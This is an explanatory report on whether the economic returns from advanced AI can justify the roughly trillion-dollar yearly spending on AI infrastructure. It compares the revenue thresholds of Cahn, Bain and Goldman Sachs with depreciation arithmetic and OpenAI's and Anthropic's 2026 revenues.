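# Can the economic returns to artificial superintelligence justify current AI infrastructure spending?

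## What is being spent, and what it would mean for it to pay off

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. No company sells such a system today. A nearer milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and many writers on AI spending say AGI where others say superintelligence. Present AI beats specialists at some tasks but does badly at others that an office worker finds easy, so firms mostly buy it as a tool for their staff to direct. That limits what they will pay for it to some of their software budget plus a share of the value of the working time it saves. A superintelligence could in principle do any desk job, and some work that nobody can do.

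Technology companies now spend close to a trillion dollars a year on AI infrastructure, meaning the chips, servers, buildings and power equipment that AI runs on. Some analysts think that AI at roughly its present level cannot repay that much, and that only far more capable AI could. Testing this claim requires carefully estimating the spending and defining "repay".

The companies spending the money differ in how much they talk about superintelligence. Meta (2026) told investors in its third-quarter results that it had hit milestones toward "personal superintelligence for everyone", including the launch of its AI product Muse. Its use of the term is closer to a product slogan than to the definition above. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the big technology companies' spending, counted no mentions of superintelligence by Amazon or Google, the two biggest spenders.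 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, publicly defended the spending to investors by pointing to the company's cloud business, AWS, which he believes can grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and reach a trillion dollars in yearly revenue within five to ten years.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose a law firm spends one dollar with an AI lab (a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that develops leading models). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, describes two main things the firm could be buying. One is a monthly subscription for each user, and the other is direct access for the firm's own software, priced per million tokens (a token is roughly a word). The lab's largest costs are skilled staff and computing. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own large data centres, so they rent computing from hyperscalers,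 companies that run very large ones.

Morgan Stanley estimates, as 李 reported in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?*, that a lab renting its computing takes in about $40.5 billion a year for each gigawatt it uses (the industry measures data-centre capacity by the electrical power it draws). The bank puts a hyperscaler's revenue from renting out a gigawatt of Nvidia's chips at about $23 billion a year. If the lab pays that rent, roughly 57 cents of each dollar a law firm pays the lab go to the hyperscaler, leaving 43 cents for staff, other costs and profit. These figures come from the bank's model, and no lab's accounts confirm them.

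The hyperscaler uses its 57 cents mainly to recover what it spent on the data centre, and also to pay for electricity and upkeep. Most of the data centre spending went to hardware vendors. Google told investors that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest to data centres. Making a server involves a chip designer such as Nvidia, a chip manufacturer such as TSMC in Taiwan, memory makers, and assemblers such as Dell. Carpinelli and colleagues describe the main segments of this hardware business as oligopolies with high profit margins and high barriers to entry.

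The order of payment matters as much as the shares. The hyperscaler bought its chips before the law firm paid, and Nvidia keeps its money whether or not the law firm renews. So the risk of too few customers falls mainly on whoever owns the data centre or has signed a long lease on it.

In practice, one company can fill several of these roles. Google helps design its own chips, runs data centres, develops models and sells them to the public. Cloud companies also invest in the labs that rent computing from them. Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, which runs its models largely on Amazon's cloud. Some of the rent that labs pay may therefore have come from investors rather than from customers such as law firms.

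### The totals, and who is in them

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for 2026 adds up to $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In 2025, Amazon spent $128 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), and Alphabet spent around $90 billion, according to an analyst on an Alphabet investor call.

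Microsoft cut its spending figure by $5 billion in October. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that the company blamed late deliveries of capacity by outside suppliers, and that its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. The total also includes spending on things other than AI, such as the robots and satellites in Amazon's $220 billion.

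The companies have so far given investors no figures for 2027, though Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet that its spending will "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to spend a trillion dollars. Forecasters give firmer numbers, but their totals cover different companies and types of spending. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by TrendForce, a market research firm, that covers nine companies, four of them Chinese. Morgan Stanley counts only the four companies above, and only their data centres.

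Goldman Sachs has at least three measures of AI spending. The first covers five US hyperscalers, and 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026) reports it alongside an estimate that they need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. The second, in EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026), covers AI investment worldwide. The third, in Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026), is the annualized rate of spending on AI hardware and intellectual property projected for each December, which is higher than the year's total when spending is rising.

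| Forecaster | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' own guidance | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta: all capex | | $720–740bn | no figure | Fitzgerald |
| Morgan Stanley | The same four: data-centre capex | $466bn | $917bn | $1.47tn | 李 |
| TrendForce | The same four plus Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu: capex | about $465bn (from its growth rate) | $957bn | over $1.5tn | Telecompaper |
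| Goldman Sachs | Five US hyperscalers: AI infrastructure | | under $800bn (from its growth rate) | $1.2tn | 东方财富网 |
| Goldman Sachs | AI investment worldwide | | $1.1tn | $1.8tn | EconoTimes |
| Goldman Sachs | AI hardware and intellectual property: yearly pace at year-end | | over $900bn | $1.4tn | Reuters |

Morgan Stanley's figure of $917 billion for the four companies' data centres is out of line with the other rows. It is well above what the same companies say they will spend on everything, and 李's account of the forecast does not explain why. The bank may be adding data centres that the companies lease, which can stay out of reported capex, and those commitments are large. Alphabet alone disclosed $924 billion of future purchase commitments and another $152 billion of obligations that include leases yet to begin. This explanation is a guess, and the companies' own guidance is the safer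 figure for 2026. The four largest spenders come to about three quarters of a trillion dollars, so "close to a trillion" holds only for the wider groups.

### What a $100 server has to earn

Suppose a server costs $100 and lasts five years. The $100 is capex, paid at the time of purchase. The owner's accounts spread that cost over the server's life as depreciation, a charge of $20 a year for wear and obsolescence. If electricity, repairs and staff cost another $10 a year, an owner with revenue of $30 a year only recovers what it spent.

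Investors want more than that, because they could have put the $100 elsewhere. A common yardstick is return on invested capital (ROIC), which is yearly operating profit after tax divided by the money invested. A 15% return on $100 is $15 a year. Leaving tax aside, the server must bring in:

$20 (wear) + $10 (running costs) + $15 (return) = $45 a year

At the US federal tax rate of 21% on profits, the owner needs $19 before tax to keep $15, which raises the required revenue to $49.

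A present-value calculation requires less revenue. Present value is what future income is worth today, after discounting for delay and risk. At 15% a year, a dollar due in one year is worth 87 cents now (1 ÷ 1.15), and a dollar due in five years is worth about 50 cents (1 ÷ 1.15⁵). Five yearly payments of $29.83 have a present value of $100, so with $10 of running costs added, revenue of about $40 a year gives a 15% return. The $45 figure is higher because it assumes a 15% return on the full $100 every year, although by the start of the fourth year the owner has recovered $60 of it through depreciation. By the present-value method, revenue of $45 a year would give a return of about 22%. The return an analyst quotes therefore depends on the method used.

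The required revenue depends heavily on the assumed five-year life. If the server earns money for only three years, the yearly wear rises to $33 and the required revenue to $58. If it lasts six, they fall to $17 and $42. Alphabet assumes six years for its servers and networking equipment, and seven to forty for data centres. According to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), about 75% of Microsoft's capex now goes on short-lived assets such as processors, up from half a year earlier, so the assets it buys now wear out sooner on average.

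Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years after they buy it, so a company that is building fast looks healthier in its profits than in its cash flow. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. The credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects those four plus Oracle and SpaceX all to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. The depreciation charges are still to come, and the ratio of capex to depreciation is above its peak in the dot-com boom, according to S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

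Morgan Stanley estimates an ROIC of about 31% for a hyperscaler that rents out chips, 25% for a lab that rents them, and up to 46% for a company that runs its own models in its own data centres, all well above the 15% bar. Those returns last only as long as customers fill the data centres at the prices the bank assumes. The estimates are also for a typical gigawatt, whereas S&P Global's reading of past cycles is that booms reverse when the return on the *next* investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it.

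### Three meanings of "pay off"

AI spending could pay off in three senses: society gains more than it spends, the AI industry as a whole earns the money back, or the particular firms that spend the money earn it back. People who argue about an AI bubble often have different senses in mind.

The $100 server shows how the answers can differ. Suppose it cost the chip maker $30 to produce, a hyperscaler bought it for $100, and its work is worth $80 a year to customers. A rival then buys an identical server and offers the same service. Neither owner can get its $100 back, so each does better running its server at any price above the $10 annual running cost than switching it off, and competition pushes the price down to $20 a year.

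Over five years the hyperscaler collects $100 and pays $50 in running costs, so it loses $50 of the $100 it paid for the server. The chip maker has made $70, which leaves the industry as a whole $20 ahead. Customers have paid $100 for work worth $400, a gain of $300, so society gains $320 in total. Discounting at 15% lowers these totals but does not change the sign of any of them. The industry's gain is the most fragile of these results. If the server had cost $60 to make instead of $30, the industry would have lost $10, while society would still have gained $290.

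The calculation for the industry includes only money from outside it. When a lab pays rent to a hyperscaler, one company's revenue is another's cost, so adding up the revenue that labs, hyperscalers and chip makers each report would count the law firm's dollar two or three times. The calculation for society also includes gains that never appear in any company's accounts, such as the $300 above, and harms that the industry does not pay for, such as higher electricity prices for people living near a data centre.

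If the server instead runs a superintelligence whose work is worth $800 a year rather than $80, society's gain grows more than tenfold. But the hyperscaler still loses $50 as long as a rival with the same system keeps the price at $20. Better AI can eliminate the hyperscaler's loss only if it raises the price customers pay or the amount of work the hyperscaler can sell. If the price had stayed at $45, the hyperscaler would have earned its 15% on work worth $80, without superintelligence.

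## How much revenue the spending requires

The $100 server had to bring in between $40 and $49 a year to give its owner a 15% return. Analysts have done the same calculation for the whole AI build-out, and three often-cited results are $1.42 trillion, $1.5 trillion and $6 trillion. These figures measure different things, so the similarity of the first two doesn't mean analysts agree, and the larger third figure doesn't mean a more pessimistic forecast. The $1.42 trillion is what six companies must collect over three specific years. The $1.5 trillion is what customers must pay over the life of one year's equipment. The $6 trillion is what the whole AI industry must take in during a single year.

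### Cahn's two doublings

David Cahn, a venture capital investor, has published a rough version of the sum about once a year since September 2023. His only input from a company's accounts is Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, takes what Nvidia expects to sell in its fourth quarter and multiplies it up to a full year, which in July 2026 must have come to about $375 billion. He doubles that, because a data centre also needs buildings, power equipment and other things besides Nvidia's chips. Then he doubles it again, because the hyperscaler and the company selling the AI product together want a 50% margin, so the data centre can account for only half of what customers pay:

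$375 billion × 2 × 2 = $1.5 trillion

By the same method, Cahn estimated the required revenue at $200 billion in 2023, $600 billion in 2024 and $840 billion in 2025. Each figure is the revenue needed over the whole working life of one year's purchases, so the figures can be added up, and Cahn puts the total since the launch of ChatGPT at roughly $3 trillion. If the equipment lasts five years, nearly all of it is still in service, and customers need to pay about $630 billion a year for it.

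Nvidia's sales have since overtaken the figure Cahn used. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, up from $89.0 billion the quarter before. Four such quarters make $430 billion, and the two doublings turn that into $1.72 trillion. Cahn himself uses the projected fourth quarter, for which Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion. If data centres keep their 93% share, the result rises to $1.93 trillion, but this overstates the pace because the forecast covers an extra week (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). Without that week, the result is about $1.8 trillion. Cahn's "$1.5 trillion question" has therefore grown to $1.7–1.8 trillion. The same calculation for the quarter a year earlier, when Nvidia sold $51.2 billion to data centres, gives $820 billion.

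Doubling Nvidia's sales to estimate total spending assumes that Nvidia supplies about 71% of the hardware by value, given Goldman Sachs's estimate that about 70% of AI capex goes on servers, chips and networking and 30% on land and buildings. That may have been roughly right in 2025, when chips that hyperscalers design for themselves made up 34% of the big four's new capacity, according to Morgan Stanley estimates reported by 李. Morgan Stanley expects that share to reach 66% in 2028. If Nvidia's share of hardware spending fell to half, the multiplier would have to be 2.9 instead of 2, and today's Nvidia sales would imply $2.5 trillion. Cahn also thinks estimates based on Nvidia's chips will increasingly be too low, partly because they leave out other companies' chips and partly because memory has become so expensive.

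He also checks his answer by doubling the hyperscalers' expected data-centre capex for 2026, about $750 billion, which again gives $1.5 trillion. The match is less reassuring than it looks, because only $60.1 billion of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-centre revenue came from hyperscalers. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses. Even if the four biggest spenders made all the hyperscale purchases, they would be spending $240 billion a year with Nvidia, about a third of their planned capex. The Nvidia revenue that Cahn starts from includes many buyers that are not hyperscalers and leaves out much of what hyperscalers buy. In July these two errors happened to cancel out.

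The 50% margin is harder to judge, since it must cover electricity, staff, research and tax as well as profit. For the $100 server, it means $200 of revenue over five years, or $40 a year, the amount that gave a 15% return by the present-value method with $10 a year of running costs. That revenue is enough for a hyperscaler selling AI directly. If a lab sells the AI instead and keeps 43 cents of each dollar, customers would have to pay about $70 a year for the hyperscaler to receive its $40. Cahn's method also ignores how long the chips last. It gives $1.5 trillion whether they last three years or eight, although customers would have to pay $500 billion a year over three years and under $190 billion a year over eight.

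### Bain's quarter of revenue

Annual spending on AI infrastructure, including upgrades to existing equipment, could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, according to Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. The consultancy Bain & Company assumes that capital spending is about 25% of revenue, as it tends to be among cloud providers, so the AI market would have to approach $6 trillion a year in revenue.

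A year earlier, Bain's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025) used the same ratio and estimated that the necessary capex of $500 billion a year would require $2 trillion in revenue. The entire increase from $2 trillion to $6 trillion therefore comes from a higher spending forecast. Under this rule, the required revenue rises with the companies' planned spending, regardless of any change in demand.

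The gap between required and likely revenue has grown faster than the requirement. In 2025 Bain assumed that companies would move all of their in-house IT budgets to the cloud and reinvest what AI could save them in sales, marketing, customer support and research, which it estimated at about 20% of those budgets. Revenue still fell $800 billion short, or 40% of the target. In 2026 Bain added up what existing kinds of AI product might sell by 2031 and found a shortfall of at least $4.2 trillion, or 70%. Part of the increase comes from the change of method, because counting redirected budgets is more generous than counting product sales.

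| Source of revenue in 2031 | Bain's estimate, per year |
|---|---|
| Consumer AI: subscriptions and advertising | $200–400bn |
| Enterprise AI: software development, sales, marketing, customer service, IT | $1.0–1.4tn |
| Chatbots that carry ads and replace much of web search | $100–200bn or more |
| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | $400bn |
| Simulations, digital twins and robots | $900bn |
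| Total of the above | $2.6–3.3tn |
| Left to find | $2.7–3.4tn |

Only the top two rows, worth $1.2–1.8 trillion, are existing uses. The $900 billion for simulations and robots depends on a 10% cut in the cost of research and manufacturing. That leaves about half of the $6 trillion without an estimate, and Bain hopes that products nobody sells yet, such as AI-designed drugs, mental health support and new battery materials, will help make up the difference. Its public summary, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), concludes that AI must do more than raise productivity to justify the investment.

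That conclusion depends heavily on the 25% ratio. At 40% the requirement would be $3.75 trillion, and at 50% it would be $3 trillion, which the named products could cover if they did well. The server example gives some idea of which ratio is reasonable. Suppose a company buys one $100 server every year, and each lasts five years. From the fifth year on it runs five servers, and if each brings in the $40 to $49 a year that a 15% return requires, the company collects $200 to $245 a year while spending $100, so its capex is 41–50% of revenue. Bain's 25% would require around twice as much revenue. The extra could pay for software engineers, sales staff and model research, which a server owner does not need, and some of it would be profit well above 15%. Bain's ratio reflects what cloud companies have been used to, and an industry could earn less and still recover its investment.

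### Goldman's sum, rebuilt

In a September 2026 report, Goldman Sachs worked from the cost of the equipment to estimate what six companies must earn between 2028 and 2030 on the data centres they pay for in 2026 and 2027. The bank expects them to spend $1.73 trillion in those two years, according to 赵颖 (2026) in *高盛测算*: $470 billion at Alphabet, $424 billion at Amazon, $327 billion at Microsoft, $309 billion at Meta, $165 billion at Oracle and $31 billion at SpaceX, which also builds AI data centres.

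The other assumptions come from 张's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？*. A gigawatt costs about $42 billion to build, so $1.73 trillion buys about 41 GW. Servers, chips and networking take 70% of this ($1.21 trillion) and last five years, while land and buildings take the other 30% ($518 billion) and last fifteen. Power, staff and maintenance cost $836 million per gigawatt each year.

Depreciation is then $242 billion a year on the hardware and $35 billion on the buildings, or $276 billion before rounding. Running 41 GW costs $34 billion. For profit, Goldman wants 15% on $863 billion, which is $129.5 billion after tax and, at a 21% tax rate, $164 billion before it. Together:

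$276 billion (wear) + $34 billion (running costs) + $164 billion (profit before tax) = $474 billion a year

Three such years add up to the headline $1.42 trillion, and each gigawatt must bring in about $11.6 billion a year. Goldman's yearly figures range from $465 billion to $476 billion, presumably because running costs rise with use. It assumes that customers use 60% of the capacity in 2028, 80% in 2029 and 85% in 2030. The low use in 2028 has a larger effect on prices, because each gigawatt in use must earn over $19 billion that year to bring the average up to $11.6 billion.

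The weak point is that the 15% return is applied to $863 billion, which is one year's average capex and half of what the companies will have spent by the end of 2027. That is a return of only 7.5% on the full $1.73 trillion. If the companies must earn 15% on the full amount, the profit before tax doubles to $328 billion, the yearly requirement rises to $638 billion, and the three-year total becomes $1.91 trillion. Goldman's report reaches nearly the same total, $1.89 trillion, at the top of its range when it raises the target to 30% of average yearly capex, which is equivalent to 15% of the full amount.

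Using the full sum is a strict test, though, because the equipment loses book value as it ages. If depreciation starts in 2028, the assets' book value falls from $1.73 trillion at the beginning of the period to about $900 billion at the end. Applying the 15% return to the average, $1.31 trillion, gives a requirement of $560 billion a year, or $1.68 trillion over the three years. A present-value calculation is more lenient still. If $474 billion a year began to arrive within a year of the spending and continued for five years, and the buildings kept earning their share for fifteen, investors would earn about 11.5% a year after tax. That is a decent return on most investments, but it is below 15%, and the money will actually arrive later than this assumes.

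Goldman intended the threshold to be undemanding. It designed the exercise for investors who feared negative returns, and it says the companies almost certainly earn more than 15% on what they have already built. Even a return of zero would require $310 billion a year to cover depreciation and running costs. That is close to the $300 billion break-even figure for five hyperscalers that 东方财富网 reported from a separate Goldman team.

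Goldman's estimate leaves out two things that raise the required revenue. The first is data centres that the companies lease or finance through separate legal entities. 赵 puts such off-balance-sheet commitments across the AI industry at about $3 trillion. The second is spending after 2027. Goldman expects the same six companies to spend another $4.14 trillion between 2028 and 2030, or $1.38 trillion a year. That is nearly three times the $474 billion a year that the earlier data centres are supposed to bring in over the same period. If the later spending needs revenue in the same proportion as the earlier spending, 82 cents on the dollar over three years, it adds $3.4 trillion to the required revenue.

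### If the chips last three years

Most of Goldman's requirement is depreciation, and most of that depends on a guess that chips keep earning revenue for five years. Some sceptics think three years is more accurate, because Nvidia releases a better generation of chips every year and customers move to it. Repeating the calculation with three years would show how much the guess matters, but estimating how long chips actually keep earning requires evidence on rents and resale.

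If the hardware lasts three years, its depreciation rises from $242 billion to $403 billion a year. With everything else unchanged, the revenue required rises by a third, from $474 billion to about $636 billion a year. Requiring a 15% return on the full sum would have almost the same effect, and making both changes brings the requirement to nearly $800 billion a year.

| Case | Revenue per year | 2028–2030 total | Per gigawatt per year |
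|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even, five-year chips | $311bn | $0.93tn | $7.6bn |
| Goldman's case with six-year chips | $434bn | $1.30tn | $10.6bn |
| Goldman's case: 15% on average yearly capex, five-year chips | $474bn | $1.42tn | $11.6bn |
| 15% on average yearly capex, three-year chips | $636bn | $1.91tn | $15.5bn |
| 15% on the full sum, five-year chips | $638bn | $1.91tn | $15.5bn |
| 15% on the full sum, three-year chips | $799bn | $2.40tn | $19.5bn |

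Even these three-year rows make the companies' position look better than it is. A chip bought in mid-2026 that lasts three years will be out of use by mid-2029, so it can't earn anything in 2030. The companies must either earn the revenue sooner or buy another $1.2 trillion of hardware to keep the same buildings in use until the end of the period.

Amazon has told investors that its servers and networking equipment pay for themselves in about three years and last five or six, 张 reports. A $100 server that yields $33 a year after running costs would return about 24% a year before tax if it lasted six years, and 20% if it lasted five. If it lasted only three, Amazon would recover its $100 but make no profit, even though its payback claim was true.

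### One gigawatt at current rents

The calculations so far give the revenue that data centres need. Morgan Stanley has estimated that a gigawatt could earn much more than Goldman's threshold at prices near today's. Both figures can be tested by applying Goldman's costs to a single gigawatt.

The gigawatt costs $42 billion, with $29.4 billion spent on hardware and $12.6 billion on land and buildings. Depreciation is $5.9 billion a year on the hardware and $0.8 billion on the buildings, and running costs add another $0.8 billion, so the owner needs just under $7.6 billion in revenue a year to break even. To earn 15% after tax on the $42 billion, the owner needs $15.5 billion a year.

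At Morgan Stanley's rent of about $22.9 billion, the owner keeps $12.1 billion after costs and tax, a 29% return on the $42 billion. The bank's own estimate is 31%, so the two banks must assume similar costs. They differ in the rent, with Goldman's threshold about half of what Morgan Stanley assumes. 智通财经's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) reports Goldman's view that computing now sells well above the long-run price in its model.

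If rent stays at $22.9 billion a year, the investment remains profitable even with short-lived chips. Three-year chips raise the owner's costs to $11.5 billion, and the return falls from 29% to 21%. But rents change as chips age. If the rent starts at $22.9 billion and falls by a quarter every year, it averages $14 billion over five years, and the return drops to 12%. If the owner scraps the hardware after three years instead, the average rent is higher, at $17.7 billion, but the purchase price is spread over fewer years, and the return is again about 12%. Chips that earn very little in their fourth and fifth years are therefore not much better than chips that fail after the third. How long chips last depends largely on how fast rents fall, and an accountant's choice between three and five years doesn't determine either.

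Newer hardware also raises the revenue required. Morgan Stanley based its rental estimate on an Nvidia Blackwell system. Nvidia says it makes about $25 billion in sales per gigawatt of Blackwell, and about $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin, the newer generation it has begun to ship. With $12.6 billion for land and buildings, a Rubin gigawatt would cost nearly $53 billion, and earning a 15% return on that would take $19.7 billion a year in revenue. Rubin chips do more computing for the same electricity, so their owner can probably charge more per gigawatt, though how much more depends on how many other owners have them.

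Companies that sell AI models collect more revenue per gigawatt than those that sell only computing. Morgan Stanley's 46% return for a company that runs its models in its own data centres is based on estimates of $30.4 billion in revenue and $17.9 billion in after-tax profit per gigawatt. At a 21% tax rate, those figures imply total expenses of about $7.7 billion. Wear and running costs on Goldman's assumptions would take up nearly $7.6 billion of that, leaving about $0.2 billion a year for researchers, sales staff and everything else. The 46% therefore seems to be the return on serving a finished model, without most of the cost of developing it. The 25% return for a lab that rents its computing may need the same caution.

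These prices may not hold for every gigawatt being built. If all 41 GW in Goldman's sum earned $22.9 billion each, the rent would be about $940 billion a year. If labs rented all of it and took in Morgan Stanley's $40.5 billion per gigawatt, their customers would pay nearly $1.7 trillion a year. Morgan Stanley forecasts $812 billion of business spending on AI in 2027. Consumers and advertisers would add to that, and much of the capacity will open later, but the bank's returns are for a gigawatt in a market that is short of computing, so they can't simply be multiplied by every gigawatt under construction.

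### The figures on one basis

The estimates from Cahn, Bain and Goldman can be compared by how much revenue each requires over the equipment's life per dollar of capex. Cahn's method sets this at $2. Goldman's $474 billion a year in revenue on $1.73 trillion of capex comes to $1.37 over five years.

Bain's rule compares a year's revenue with a year's capex, so it has to be converted into revenue over the equipment's life. If a company spends the same amount every year, as in the five-server example, its revenue in any one year equals what a single year's equipment earns over its whole life. Bain's rule then requires each dollar of equipment to earn $4 over its life. When spending is growing, the required figure is higher, because most of the year's revenue has to come from older, smaller purchases.

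The table below applies each rule to the same $1.73 trillion and spreads the revenue over five years.

| Calculation | Headline figure | What the headline counts | Revenue per $1 of capex | Revenue per year on $1.73tn | Per gigawatt per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman | $1.42tn | Three years of six hyperscalers' revenue | $1.37 | $474bn | $11.6bn |
| Goldman, with 15% on the full sum | $1.91tn | The same | $1.85 | $638bn | $15.5bn |
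| Cahn | $1.5tn | Customers' payments over the life of one year's equipment | $2 | $690bn | $16.8bn |
| Bain | $6tn | One year's revenue of the AI market, in 2031 | $4 | $1.38tn | $33.6bn |

The highest estimate is still almost three times the lowest, partly because the estimates count different companies' revenue. Goldman counts what hyperscalers collect, and some of that is rent from labs, which have to charge their own customers more than they pay. If hyperscalers rented all their AI capacity to labs, and labs paid them 57 cents of each dollar of revenue, Goldman's $474 billion would correspond to about $830 billion from final customers, more than Cahn's figure. Hyperscalers also sell AI directly, so the true equivalent is somewhere between $474 billion and $830 billion.

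The rest of the range is mostly profit and overheads. Bain's $33.6 billion per gigawatt falls between Morgan Stanley's estimates for a company running models on its own hardware ($30.4 billion) and for a lab that rents ($40.5 billion), and Morgan Stanley thinks both businesses earn far more than 15%. So the $6 trillion is roughly what the industry would take in if it kept today's prices on every gigawatt. Investors could be repaid with less revenue, unless the costs that Morgan Stanley seems to leave out are very large.

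This affects the claim that only far more capable AI could repay the spending. If capex levels off at the $1.5 trillion a year that Bain forecasts for 2031, Goldman's rule requires about $2.1 trillion a year in revenue for the hyperscalers, which might mean up to $3.6 trillion from final customers. Cahn's rule requires $3 trillion. The products that Bain can name and estimate are worth $2.6–3.3 trillion. On these two rules, those products come close to paying for the build-out if they all arrive on time and sell as well as Bain hopes, and ordinary forecasting error could open or close the remaining gap. On Bain's rule, nearly half the money has to come from something new. Existing uses, at $1.2–1.8 trillion, fall short on all three rules.

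Peter Berezin of BCA Research, an investment research firm, gives an estimate well outside the range. He thinks that repaying all the capex could take as much as $10 trillion of AI revenue a year if data-centre spending stays at its current level. 赵 reports the figure without the workings, so it is unclear what margins or equipment life Berezin assumed.

None of the three calculations models superintelligence. Cahn has argued that only AGI could justify the spending, but his calculation here doesn't include AI's abilities. Goldman's threshold depends on costs and a target return, and the most advanced products on Bain's list are robots, new drugs and new materials. Superintelligence would change both the revenue companies could hope for and the chip life on which the required revenue depends. Old chips would keep earning for longer if a system could do much more valuable work on existing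 hardware, but they might become worthless sooner if it was good at designing new ones. If chips lasted two years, Goldman's threshold would rise from $474 billion a year to about $840 billion.

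## What AI companies earn now, and how firm the demand is

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion a year at that rate. Goldman's threshold implies $474–830 billion a year for 2028 to 2030. The two labs' combined quarterly revenue was about $5 billion a year earlier, so it has grown more than fivefold and would have to grow by about the same factor again to reach that range.

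### Two sets of accounts

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to file accounts before selling shares to the public. It applied to list on the Nasdaq on 26 October and added its unaudited third-quarter results a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes those results at length. OpenAI is still private, and its figures come from press reports based on investor documents and unnamed insiders. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects those reports.

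| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10bn |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4bn | about $3.5bn (from its growth rate) |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter of 2026 | $2.5bn profit | $10.9bn loss |
| As a share of revenue | 15% | –109% |
| Run-rate revenue, end of September 2026 | about $71bn | about $50bn |

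Run-rate revenue is a company's latest pace of sales projected over a year, not what it earned in a year. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. On 31 October this gave $81 billion. Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* that four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is only $68 billion. Most of the difference is growth, since the run rate reflects sales in October and the quarterly figure reflects average sales around mid-August. But the method also projects a single month's sales over a whole year, and October was very strong, with the run rate up 14%. Anthropic warns investors that this growth will slow, possibly sharply.

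The two labs also count sales through cloud companies differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this is why OpenAI's run rate is $50 billion by its own accounting but was about $70 billion in the version it prepared for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's. Counted the same way, the two labs' run rates were almost equal in September. The larger figure is the better guide to whether customers can repay the build-out because it counts everything they pay, including the cloud provider's share.

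Their costs are much further apart. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That profit rose by only about $0.3 billion while revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or roughly five cents for each extra dollar of revenue. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, which arose because notes that investors can convert into shares became more valuable.

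OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 in the second quarter. This measure excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it, the quarter's operating loss was at least $13.5 billion.

Anthropic's accounts can also be used to check Morgan Stanley's model, in which a lab spends 57 cents of each dollar of revenue on renting computing. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion, or 48 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Two quarters earlier, it spent about $1.50 per dollar of revenue. The bank's figure is therefore plausible for a lab that is doing well, but far too optimistic for one still building up its sales.

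### Revenue against the forecasts

Most forecasters expected less than this. In October, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, reviewed 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that AI company leaders were the main group whose predictions were too optimistic, and only slightly so. Assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have produced good forecasts.

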